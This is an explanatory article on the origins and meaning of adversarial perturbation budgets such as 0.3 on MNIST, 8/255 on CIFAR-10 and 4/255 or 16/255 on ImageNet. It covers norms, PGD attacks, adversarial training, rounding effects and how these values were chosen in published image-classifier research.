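# How perturbation budgets such as 8/255 were chosen for adversarial robustness, and what they commit to

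## What a perturbation budget is and how to read 8/255

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most research on the subject concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of categories, and most of it limits the attacker to small changes. The perturbation budget, or epsilon (ε), is the largest change the attacker may make to an input, in a stated unit of measurement. It is part of the threat model, the stated assumptions about what the attacker knows, wants and may do.

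Papers commonly use budgets of 0.3 on MNIST (handwritten digits), 8/255 on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and 4/255 or 16/255 on ImageNet (larger photographs). *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) still describes 8/255 as the common choice on benchmarks such as CIFAR-10.

### An image as a list of numbers

A computer stores an image as a list of whole numbers from 0 to 255. A greyscale image has one number per pixel, where 0 is black and 255 is white. A colour image has three per pixel, for red, green and blue. Before the image reaches a neural network, code usually divides every number by 255, so the values run from 0 to 1 and one brightness level becomes 1/255, or about 0.0039. A budget of 8/255 is therefore eight brightness levels, or roughly 3% of the full range.

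MNIST images are 28 by 28 pixels in grey, or 784 numbers each. CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels in colour, or 3,072 numbers. Both datasets have ten categories. ImageNet has 1,000, and models usually read its photographs at a fixed size, often 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. But some models use other sizes. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) attacked a network that takes ImageNet pictures at 299 by 299, or 268,203 numbers.

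### Three ways to measure a change

Call the original image x and the attacker's change δ, a list of numbers as long as the image, so that the altered image is x + δ. A norm turns the whole list δ into a single size. Carlini and Wagner describe the three in common use:

- The l-infinity norm is the largest change made to any single value, however many values change.
- The l2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of δ: square every entry, add the squares, take the square root.
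- The l0 norm is the number of pixels changed, however large the change to each.

These norms can give very different sizes for the same change to an image. If one black pixel in a CIFAR-10 picture turns white, the l0 norm, counted in pixels, is 1, and the l-infinity norm is also 1 (the full range). The l2 norm is the square root of 3, about 1.73, because three colour values each moved by 1. If all 3,072 values in the original picture instead rise by eight levels, the l0 norm is 1,024 and the l-infinity norm is only 8/255, but the l2 norm is about 1.74, almost the same as for the single pixel.

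Attacks also differ in how they count changed pixels. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once if any of its three values changes, while an earlier attack they compare against counted each colour separately, so one pixel could count as three. They say no norm perfectly measures what people perceive as similar, and they use all three norms because earlier work did.

A norm and a budget ε together define the set of images x + δ for which δ has norm at most ε and every pixel value of x + δ stays between 0 and 255. For the l-infinity norm, this set is a box around the original image x.

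### One CIFAR-10 image at 8/255

If one value in a CIFAR-10 image is 100, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 may set it to any of the 17 whole numbers from 92 to 108. In *cifar10 challenge*, the instructions for a public contest to break their network, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) let the attacker perturb all pixels independently. So if all 3,072 values in the image are between 8 and 247, the attacker can choose from 17^3072, or about 10^3780, images.

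Values near 0 or 255 have less room to move. A value of 3 can only range from 0 to 11, and a value of 255 can only fall as far as 247, which leaves nine settings. An image made up entirely of 0s and 255s would still have about 10^2931 neighbours.

The box contains the original brightened by eight levels throughout, and the original with faint noise that raises or lowers each value by eight levels. It usually does not contain the original shifted sideways by one pixel, because values along sharp edges would change by far more than eight levels. The images furthest from the original in l2 distance are at the corners of the box, where every value has moved by eight levels. Their distance is 8/255 times the square root of 3,072, or about 1.74.

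### Attack and training in one formula

Nobody can check 10^3780 images one at a time, so attackers search. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who took 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST, wrote the attacker's search and the defender's training as one problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

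Here x is an image from the data distribution D, y is its correct label, and θ stands for the model's parameters. L is the loss, which grows as the model gives the correct label less probability. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, and the budget appears only in S.

In the inner part of the formula, the attacker searches S for the change to each image that makes the loss largest. In the outer part, training adjusts θ so that this worst loss is small on average. This procedure is called adversarial training, and the formula is still used. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) starts from it and uses 8/255 as its example of a fixed budget.

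Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to carry out the inner search. It repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The gradient shows, for each value in the image, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The sign function keeps this direction and discards the gradient's size. Every value then moves by a fixed step α, and the projection Π clips any value outside the box to the nearest face.

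On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of two levels each, from a random starting point inside the box. If the value that was 100 starts at 97 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, it moves to 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107. The next step would take it to 109, but the projection returns it to 108, where it stays. Seven steps cover at most 14 levels of a box 16 levels wide, so a value that starts at 92 cannot reach the opposite face. Their harder test ran 20 steps. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the older fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of the full size ε.

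### Robust accuracy and certified accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 87.3% on unaltered images. With ε fixed at eight levels, it scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against 20-step PGD. A better search can only lower the figure, which is why *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) labels its robust accuracies as upper bounds. On the *mnist challenge* leaderboard (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), the bound for their MNIST network fell from 89.62% in November 2017 to 88.00% in August 2021, at a constant budget of 0.3.

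True robust accuracy can never rise as the budget grows, because each larger box contains every smaller one. A rise in measured accuracy is a sign of a weak attack. Teymourian and colleagues found such a rise in a network trained with single-step attacks at 8/255. Its accuracy against FGSM fell sharply at 2/255 but was unexpectedly high at 6/255. The network had learned to resist particular step lengths, and the multi-step PGD attack broke it.

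Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a model's true accuracy under attack. It is the share of test images for which a proof shows that no change within the budget alters the model's correct answer. Carlini and Wagner describe proof as the sounder route but much harder in practice. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) reports certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by l2 radius, for classifiers that average their answers over many noisy copies of the input. One of its models falls from 77% at radius 0 to 51% at radius 0.5 and zero at radius 1.0. The proof fails at that last radius, but this does not show that an attack exists. Another model, which uses heavier noise, starts at only 48% but still has 16% at radius 1.75. The whole 8/255 box lies within an l2 distance of 1.74, so for those 16% of images the proof covers the box too.

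### Equal-looking numbers are not equal budgets

*Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment* (2024) follows common practice in testing at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and at 4/255 on ImageNet. The ImageNet attacker can change each value by only half as much, but has 49 times as many values to change.

| Dataset and image size | Values per image | Budget (l-infinity) | Whole levels each way | Largest l2 length | ε × number of values |
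|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 × 28 grey | 784 | 0.3 | 76 | 8.4 | 235 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 colour | 3,072 | 8/255 | 8 | 1.74 | 96 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 colour | 150,528 | 4/255 | 4 | 6.1 | 2,361 |

The last column comes from an argument by Goodfellow and colleagues about why small changes do so much damage. A linear model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. The shift therefore grows with n, even though each value changes by only ε. If the weights have the same average size, 4/255 at ImageNet resolution moves the total about 24 times as far as 8/255 does on CIFAR-10. Real networks are not linear and their weights differ in size, so the column gives only a rough idea of how the effect of a budget grows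 with resolution. At 299 by 299 pixels, the same 4/255 has a largest l2 length of 8.1.

Budgets in the l2 norm need the same care. *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) trained models with l2 budgets of 4, 8 and 12 on images of 224 by 224 pixels, and with 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 on CIFAR-10, and gave both sets the same names. Spread evenly, a budget of 8 on the larger images changes each value by about 5.3 levels, and 0.8 on CIFAR-10 changes each by about 3.7. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses 8/255 for l-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 for l2 attacks. Neither budget's set of allowed perturbations contains the other's. The l2 attacker can use the whole budget to change one colour value from 0 to 255, which the l-infinity attacker cannot do, while the corners of the l-infinity box have an l2 length well above 1.0.

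### Units and rounding

The same budget appears in print as 8, 8.0, 8/255 and 0.031. In one paper, Mądry and colleagues give ε = 0.3 for MNIST on the 0-to-1 scale and ε = 8 for CIFAR-10 on the 0-to-255 scale. One table in *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) mixes the two scales, listing a budget of 8 next to a step of 2/255.

Preprocessing causes worse confusion, because many pipelines rescale the pixel values again before they reach the network, and some papers state the budget on that second scale. If code divides each value by a standard deviation of 0.25, a budget of 8/255 becomes about 0.125. The best-known picture in the field, in which Goodfellow and colleagues changed an ImageNet classifier's answer, has ε = .007 in its caption. They explain that this is one level, the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after the network's conversion to real numbers, although .007 on the plain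 0-to-1 scale would be nearly two levels. Their CIFAR-10 experiment used ε = .1 on data that preprocessing had brought to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so that budget does not mean 25 levels out of 255.

Some code sets ε to 8/256, which is 7.97 levels, or to 0.031, which is 7.9. While the image stays in decimal form, these differ from eight levels by about 1% or less. Saving it as an ordinary 8-bit file makes every value a whole number, so the largest change within the budget is seven levels instead of eight. That leaves 15 settings per value instead of 17, and about 10^3613 possible images instead of 10^3780. Converting to whole numbers can also push an image over the budget. With a budget of 8/256, an attacker can move the value 100 up to 107.97 or down to 92.03. *DMS* (2024) lists truncating (dropping the decimals) and rounding to the nearest integer among the usual ways to make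 such values whole. Truncating gives 107 and 92, and rounding gives 108 and 92. Both 92 and 108 are eight levels from 100, just over the limit.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy at fixed budgets, flags this difference. Its page for CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories, marks three entries as using 0.031 instead of 8/255. The highest of the three has 30.20% robust accuracy and 62.55% accuracy on unaltered images. If accuracy fell evenly as the budget grew, adding the missing tenth of a level would lower its robust accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points. The entries directly above and below it are less than 0.2 points away, so a drop that size could change its rank.

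Rounding also affects attacks that stay well inside the budget. Carlini and Wagner note that it rarely changes whether an attack succeeds at ε = 0.1, but that their own attacks make such small changes that they had to round before counting a success. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) explains that an image pushed just across the boundary between two categories can fall back when its values are rounded to whole numbers. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that the common png and jpg formats force an attacker to round. In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) tested 20 open-source attack tools and found that 14 succeeded less often once the images were converted to valid files, with success rates falling from 100% to 10% in the worst cases. The problem is milder at a budget of eight levels, because rounding to the nearest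 integer moves a value by at most half a level, which is a sixteenth of that budget but half of a one-level budget.

### Invisible, label-preserving, secure

The image format supplies one natural budget. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier has no good reason to respond to a change smaller than the precision of its input, which for 8-bit images means less than 1/255. Even a change of one level can be enough for an attacker. Carlini and Wagner made an ImageNet network misclassify pictures by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel value. But the standard budgets run from four to 76 levels, far above the precision of the file, so they need some other justification, and researchers have offered three.

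The most familiar justification for a perturbation budget is that people cannot see the change. Mądry and colleagues chose S, the set of allowed perturbations, so that it "captures perceptual similarity between images", and left fuller notions of similarity to future research.

A weaker claim is that the change, visible or not, does not alter the correct label. The min-max formula depends on this, because it compares the model's output with the original label y for every image in the set. If the set contains an image that people would label differently, training teaches the model the wrong answer there. This must happen once the budget is large enough. Mądry and colleagues observe that an attacker who may move every value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey. With a smaller budget, the label can stay correct even when the change is easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues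 used 0.25 on MNIST, where the pixels are nearly all ink or no ink, and reported that people read the altered digits without difficulty.

Mądry and colleagues wrote that a small value of the inner loss guarantees that "no allowed attack will fool the network", and they compared their attacker, who uses only gradients, with the computationally limited attacker of modern cryptography. The guarantee covers only attacks inside S, the set of allowed perturbations. Someone who can edit an image file can change a pixel value by nine levels as easily as by eight, so a budget of 8/255 does not measure security against them.

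## Where 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 came from

The earliest attacks needed no perturbation budget. Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who first described adversarial examples in 2013, searched for the image closest to the original in l2 distance that a network would put in a chosen wrong class. The search determined the size of the change. Carlini and Wagner still worked this way in 2016 and compared attacks by how little distortion each one needed.

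The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε, so its user has to pick ε before the attack starts. In describing the method, Carlini and Wagner wrote that ε should be "sufficiently small so as to be undetectable", but researchers often picked much larger values than that.

### From sensor precision to 0.25

Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced FGSM, began with the precision of the input. They argued that when the categories are well separated, a classifier should give x and x + δ the same label whenever the l-infinity norm of δ is below some ε, chosen so that the sensor or file format would discard changes that small.

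This argument supports the choice of the L∞ norm as well as the size of the budget. Limited precision affects each value separately, so the largest change to any single value matters and the number of changed values does not. It also doesn't depend on facts about human eyesight.

The MNIST experiments in the same paper used ε = 0.25, which is 63 whole levels and far beyond that precision. A softmax classifier, which has a single layer of weights, got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong. A maxout network, a deeper model of the time, got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

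Goodfellow and colleagues justified their perturbation size in a footnote. Because MNIST pixels are nearly all ink or no ink, they expected a classifier to handle changes within a range of width 0.5, which allows 0.25 on either side of the original value.

In effect, they based the precision argument on the drawing instead of the file format. The file has 256 levels, but a pen stroke uses about two of them, so finer distinctions carry little meaning. Later in the paper they referred to the ε "associated with the precision of our features", and in the next sentence they reported good results from adversarial training at 0.25.

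The argument is weaker in this second form, because storage discards a change of half a level but keeps a change of 63 levels. The argument now rests on the claim that the digit is still the same digit. The footnote supports this only with the remark that people can easily read such images, and gives no figures. The same reasoning would allow any change below 0.5 to a pixel that is exactly 0 or 1, and Goodfellow and colleagues did not explain why they stopped at half of that.

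*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* treats adversarial training largely as a way to make networks more accurate on ordinary digits. Training at 0.25 lowered the maxout network's error on unaltered test images from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network averaged 0.782% over five runs. That gain was enough to justify the training, which also cut error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%.

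For CIFAR-10 they used a budget of 0.1 and gave no reason for the size. A convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images. The preprocessed data had a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the budget was about a fifth of a standard deviation. If the raw pixel values have a standard deviation of about a quarter of their range, and the preprocessing only rescaled them, the budget equals 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 13 levels. If the preprocessing also mixed neighbouring pixels, the budget has no exact equivalent in levels. The estimate is the same order of magnitude as the later value of 8, but none of these papers connects the two.

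### How 0.3 spread

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, by Papernot, Goodfellow, Jha and colleagues, contains an early use of 0.3 on MNIST. The paper first appeared online in February 2016, but the figures below come from the version published at a security conference in April 2017, so 0.3 may have been added after the first draft.

They attacked a network without seeing inside it. They uploaded MNIST to MetaMind, an online service that trained a classifier for them and returned only a label for each image they sent. They started by sending 150 test digits and trained a substitute network on the labels that came back. They then made new images by changing the old ones slightly in the directions that most changed the substitute's output, and had MetaMind label those too. After six rounds, they used FGSM on the substitute to alter digits and sent the altered digits to MetaMind.

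Papernot and colleagues tried several values of ε against the MetaMind service. At 0.3, the service misclassified 84.24% of the altered digits, the figure given in the abstract. The rate was 78.72% with a substitute model whose training began with 100 digits the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad. They described ε as a trade-off, in which a larger value fools the classifier more often but makes the change easier for people to detect. They described the MetaMind perturbation as "not affecting human recognition".

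The MNIST budget may have risen from 0.25 to 0.3 because an attack crafted on a substitute model needs a larger perturbation than one crafted on the target itself. Against an MNIST network that Papernot and colleagues trained themselves, the substitute attack fooled the target on 22.35% of digits at ε = 0.25 and 85.22% at ε = 0.5. This explanation is an inference from those figures, which suggest that small increases in ε make the attack much more successful.

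They also used budgets above 0.3, comparing substitute architectures at 0.4 and running the attack on German road signs from 0.01 to 0.5. They had subtracted the mean from the road-sign images and divided by the standard deviation, so 0.3 meant 0.3 standard deviations, a much smaller change than 0.3 of the full range. They called the signs altered at 0.3 hard for people to distinguish, and between 64.24% and 69.03% of those signs fooled the target network.

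Software then helped to spread the number. CleverHans is a library of ready-made attacks that both Papernot and Goodfellow worked on. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) includes a sample sentence for reporting results, which describes a test set "modified by fgsm with eps of 0.3". The sentence is only an illustration, and users are supposed to state whatever settings they chose. The text for version 2.1.0 is also dated 2018, so it is evidence of how familiar 0.3 had become, not of where it started.

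*Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (2017) shows the value 0.3 spreading along with the attack method and software. It used the substitute procedure of Papernot and colleagues, ran it with CleverHans, and applied FGSM with ε = 0.3 to both MNIST and CIFAR-10. On the 0-to-1 scale, 0.3 is about 76 pixel levels, more than nine times the eight levels that later became standard for CIFAR-10. Researchers had therefore not yet agreed on 8 at the end of 2017.

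*Ensemble Adversarial Training* also uses 0.3 on MNIST, with an iterated form of FGSM. It first appeared in May 2017, a month before the paper by Mądry and colleagues, who borrowed one of its network designs for their tests. But its MNIST appendix discusses their results, so at least that text was written later and cannot show which group used 0.3 first.

Other values were in use. In 2015, Uri Shaham, Yutaro Yamada and Sahand Negahban reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, a result that Mądry and colleagues rejected for reasons explained below.

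### Mądry and colleagues' choice of 0.3 and 8

Until June 2017, ε had mostly been a setting of the attack. Mądry and colleagues then stated the guarantee first and trained a network to meet it, so any number they used to define S, the set of allowed changes, became part of the definition of a robust network.

Madry et al. justified the shape of S, the set of allowed perturbations, by appealing to perceptual similarity and citing Goodfellow's paper for the l-infinity ball as a natural notion of an adversarial change. They stated the size of S only when describing their experiments, which used ε = 0.3 for MNIST and ε = 8 for CIFAR-10. They gave no reason for either number and cited no earlier work for them.

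They tested the MNIST network against l2 attacks and printed sample images with changes of l2 norm up to 4. They wrote that these changes were large enough to make people misclassify the digits too. They made no similar comment about changes of 0.3 or 8 in the l-infinity norm.

Madry and colleagues soon used these numbers as contest rules. On the MNIST challenge page, attackers may change each pixel by at most 0.3, the same limit the organisers had used to train the network. On the CIFAR-10 page, the limit is 8.0 on the 0-to-255 scale. Neither page gives a reason for its limit. The stated aims of the MNIST contest were to clarify the state of the art and to make later work easier to reproduce and compare, and any fixed limit would have served them.

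Sharma and Chen (2017) soon objected to the limit of 0.3 in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, calling it an unrealistic constraint on an attacker. They found that noise at 0.3 was visually obvious in images that did not fool the network. If they were right, the MNIST budget did not fit the perceptual reason Mądry and colleagues gave for S.

The origin of 8 is harder to trace than that of 0.3. It is a power of two, four times the training step of two levels, and half the budget of 16 levels that researchers were using on ImageNet. These facts are consistent with a choice made for convenience, but they don't establish the actual reason.

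### Why a network can withstand 0.3 on MNIST

A budget of 76 levels would be very large on most photographs, but not on MNIST, because nearly every MNIST pixel is close to 0 or 1. With ε = 0.3, a background pixel at 0 can rise to at most 0.3, and an ink pixel at 1 can fall to at most 0.7. Setting every value below 0.5 to 0 and every value above 0.5 to 1 would therefore restore these pixels exactly.

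The exceptions are grey pixels, mostly along the edges of strokes. At ε = 0.3, the attacker can choose which side of 0.5 a pixel ends up on only if its value is between 0.2 and 0.8. A value of 0.4, for example, can become anything from 0.1 to 0.7. According to *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, the thresholded versions of an original and an altered digit differ in at most 6% of their values, or about 47 of 784. Thresholding therefore limits an attacker who can change every pixel by up to 0.3 to flipping a few dozen pixels, mostly at the edges of strokes.

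The network of Mądry and colleagues learned something similar by itself. When they looked at its first layer, they found that it used only three of its 32 filters, and that each of those had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter no longer compares neighbouring pixels. It computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x - \beta)$$

for each pixel x, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and α and β are constants. The output is zero until the pixel is bright enough. If α is 1 and β is, say, 0.5, any pixel below 0.2 gives zero before and after an attack of size 0.3. The next layer received three copies of the digit, each cut off at a different brightness. In the final layer the network had also learned to be reluctant to predict certain digits, probably those that are easiest to attack.

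It is less clear whether someone could build the same robustness by hand. Mądry and colleagues put these features into a network without adversarial training, and a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test image. But in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, a standard network with thresholded inputs and no adversarial training was about as robust as Mądry's.

The two experiments remove different changes. A filter like the one above removes changes to the background but lets changes to the ink through, because its output still rises with the pixel value above the cut-off. Full thresholding removes both. It also gives PGD no gradient to follow, which can make a model look stronger than it is under a gradient attack, but the 6% limit holds for any attack.

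A network can't filter out perturbations to CIFAR-10's colour photographs by thresholding pixels, as it can on MNIST. CIFAR-10 pixel values are spread over the whole range, so some will lie within eight levels of any threshold.

### The limit at 0.5

Thresholding stops working at a budget of ε = 0.5, because the attacker can then turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier gives that grey image one label, which is wrong for every image from another class. The true robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 or above therefore cannot exceed the share of the most common class. In the MNIST test set that is the digit 1, with 1,135 of 10,000 images, or 11.35%.

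Mądry and colleagues made this objection to the reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. The earlier paper had tested its network only against FGSM, which was too weak to find the grey image or anything like it.

Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, proved a similar result for an idealised dataset. It has two categories, each with a template in which every pixel is −1 or 1. Each pixel of an image matches its category's template with probability 1/2 + t and otherwise has the opposite value. The best robust classifier takes the sign of each pixel and picks the template that matches more of them. The attack does not raise this classifier's error when ε is below 1, but raises it to one half, the same as guessing, when ε is 1 or more. The pixels span a range of 2, so this threshold corresponds to 0.5 on the usual 0-to-1 scale.

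For perfectly binary images, every budget below 0.5 is equally easy to withstand. Real digits have some grey pixels, and an attacker can flip more of them as ε grows. The structure of MNIST explains why a large budget is possible, but not why it should be 0.3 rather than 0.25 or 0.45.

### Training collapsed just above 0.3

Researchers found a different kind of limit when they trained at larger budgets. Sharma and Chen retrained the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues at ten budgets from 0.1 to 1.0. At each budget they ran PGD for 40 steps, with steps large enough for every pixel to reach any value in its range.

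| Training budget | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered digits | 99.38% | 99% | 98.16% | 11.35% | 10.28% | 11.35% |
| Accuracy under PGD at the same budget | 95.53% | 92.65% | 91.14% | 11.35% | 10.28% | 11.35% |

From 0.4 on, the network no longer distinguished between the digits. Answering "1" to every test image gives an accuracy of 11.35%, and always answering "7" gives 10.28%. From 0.5 upwards, no classifier could exceed 11.35%, for the reason above. At 0.4 a much better network is possible, so the failure there came from the training.

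Sharma and Chen concluded that 0.3 is the largest budget at which this network can be trained, which they thought made sense because larger changes are clearly visible. But visibility cannot be the cause, because what people can see plays no part in training the network. They also tested budgets in steps of 0.1, so their results don't show where between 0.3 and 0.4 the collapse begins.

Shaeiri and colleagues narrowed the limit to about 0.35, above which the loss on attacked training images did not fall. Changing the architecture, the optimizer, the learning rate and the attack settings made little difference. Starting from a network already trained at 0.3 did help. After only five more epochs (passes through the data) at 0.4, it reached 90% accuracy under PGD at 0.4, compared with 15% for a network trained only at 0.3. Raising the budget from zero by 0.01 per epoch also worked, with 91%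 accuracy.

They explained the difference by plotting the loss along a straight line from a network's starting weights to its final ones. At small budgets, the loss fell smoothly from a random start. At larger budgets, the curve had humps, which gradient-based training does not easily cross. When training at 0.4 started from the weights of a network trained at 0.3, the loss again fell almost smoothly. Starting from the weights of a network trained the ordinary, non-adversarial way gave no benefit.

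At 0.5 the method also seemed to succeed, with 80% accuracy under the attack used in training. Shaeiri and colleagues knew this could not be right, because true robust accuracy at 0.5 cannot exceed 11.35%. Accuracy fell to 30% under an attack with 1,000 smaller steps, and to between 14% and 20% under a version of PGD that used the actual gradient instead of only its sign. These figures are still above the ceiling, so stronger attacks must exist. At 0.4, neither the 1,000-step attack nor the actual-gradient version of PGD made a significant difference.

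### Did trainability pick the numbers?

The standard MNIST budget is thus the largest multiple of 0.1 at which the usual training method still works. Mądry and colleagues may have raised the budget until training failed and kept the last value that worked, but this is an inference that no source confirms.

Their paper gives it some support. They had seen the same kind of collapse in networks that were too small, which ended up predicting one fixed class when trained against PGD. They also reported that their trained network's accuracy dropped sharply at budgets just above 0.3. They presented robustness to large perturbations on MNIST as one of their successes, which is a reason to report the largest budget that worked.

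The main evidence against the idea that 0.3 came from a search is that the value was already in use. Papernot and colleagues had published it two months earlier as an attack setting, in work that involved no adversarial training against PGD, so Mądry and colleagues could have adopted a familiar value. Sharma and Chen ran their experiments after the choice was made, so their results show what a search would have found but not whether anyone ran one.

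Both accounts may be partly true. Even if the number came from earlier attacks, Mądry and colleagues still had to be able to train a network with it, and an inherited 0.4 would have given them one that classified every image as "1". Shaeiri and colleagues moved the point of failure past 0.4 by starting from better weights, which shows that the failure would have had little to do with the handwritten digits themselves. To the extent that 0.3 was chosen because networks could be trained with it, the budget reflects what one training method could do in 2017.

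For 8/255 on CIFAR-10 the case is weaker, because there is no comparable cliff. Shaeiri and colleagues repeated their experiment with a network trained at 8/255, and measured accuracy under PGD at three budgets:

| How the CIFAR-10 network was trained | Unaltered images | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 8/255 only | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| At 8/255, then at 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
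| At 8/255, then at 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

Training at 16/255 was possible from this starting point, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 12 percentage points. At 32/255 the best network reached 16% accuracy, not far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten equally sized categories. In these figures, accuracy falls steadily as the budget grows, with no natural stopping point at 8/255.

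Some budgets on such a slope are still more useful for research than others. At 32/255 almost every method would score close to chance, so comparisons would show little. At 8/255 the wide network of Mądry and colleagues scored 45.8% against 20-step PGD, and a network a tenth as wide scored 43.7%, which gave them a result to report and left plenty of room for improvement. They called their CIFAR-10 robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory", and expected larger networks to raise it. They did not say whether they chose 8/255 because it gave a meaningful result with room to improve.

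## ImageNet and vision-language models: from 16/255 to 4/255 and back

Researchers recorded more of their reasons for ImageNet budgets than for CIFAR-10 budgets, and they changed the ImageNet budget more often. The best-known early budget was the .007 in Goodfellow and colleagues' panda figure, which is one brightness level, the smallest step an 8-bit file can store. Less than two years later the working limit was 16 levels. By 2019 some researchers thought 16 was too much, and tests of classifiers moved towards 4. Researchers who study black-box attacks stayed at 16.

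### Why Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio stopped at 16

In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether adversarial images still fool a classifier after someone prints them and photographs the printouts with a phone. They first compared three attacks on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, using all 50,000 validation images and budgets from 2/255 to 128/255.

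FGSM halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest budgets. Accuracy then stayed at about that level until 32 and fell almost to zero at 128. At 128 the noise made the pictures unrecognisable to people as well, so the network's failure there was unsurprising. An iterative attack was far more effective. It pushed each image towards the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, and it made the network misclassify most images at small budgets.

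"Adversarial examples in the physical world" limited all its later experiments to perturbations of 16/255 or less, because people perceive such changes only as "a small noise (if perceived at all)" and the attacks already produce many misclassified images within that limit.

The remark about noise sets an upper limit on the budget, because people will notice a change above some size. The remark about misclassified images can only set a lower limit. It shows that the budget is large enough for an experiment to have something to measure, whether or not a person would see the change. This lower limit also depends on the network. Attacks on a more robust classifier would need a larger budget to succeed, so the same reasoning would support a larger budget even though people would notice the changes just as easily as before.

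In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) ran the least-likely-class attack on an ordinary Inception v3 that scored 78.3% on unaltered images. Its accuracy fell to 23.3% at a budget of 2, 5.5% at 4, 1.8% at 8 and 0.7% at 16. A budget of 4 would have been enough to show that the network was fragile, so the case for going up to 16 rests on the claim about noise, which Kurakin and colleagues supported with sample pictures and their own judgement.

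The use of a camera may have been another reason for choosing 16. They deliberately controlled lighting, angle and distance only loosely, because the resulting variation could destroy changes that depend on exact pixel values. A larger change is more likely to survive, but they did not give this as a reason.

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* also applied adversarial training to ImageNet, after earlier work on small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. Networks trained at one fixed budget became robust only to that budget, so Kurakin and colleagues drew a new one for every training image. They used a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 8, ignored the sign, and cut it off at 16. The average training budget was about 5.8 levels, well below the maximum of 16.

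The trained network kept about 74% accuracy against a one-step attack at budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255. Accuracy didn't fall as the budget grew, which suggested that the attack was weak. Against the iterative least-likely-class attack, the same kind of network scored 29.1% at 2, 7.5% at 4 and 1.5% at 16.

### The 2017 competition

The same three researchers then organised a public contest for Google Brain as part of NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the contest. Teams submitted attacks, which altered images, or defences, which classified them, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence on 5,000 new ImageNet-like pictures. The final round had 91 attacks designed to cause any wrong answer, 65 designed to cause a particular one, and 107 defences.

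For each batch of 100 images, the contest organisers picked a budget of 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 or 16/255 at random and told the attacking program which one applied. Their code then clipped the program's output to that limit. The average budget was therefore 10/255.

The contest ran again in 2018 under the name CAAD. *CAAD 2018* (2018), a paper by a competing team, gives the limit as a whole number from 4 to 16, chosen by the organisers at test time. It says the limits on attackers were meant to keep distortions "visually imperceptible". This claim is stronger than that of the physical-world paper, which accepted that people might see a small noise.

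Competitors concentrated on the top of the range. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) describes the network that won the defence track, which removes adversarial noise before classification and was trained on 14 kinds of attack, all at a budget of 16. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), from the team that won both attack tracks, describes one targeted attack program for budgets below 8 and another for 8 and above.

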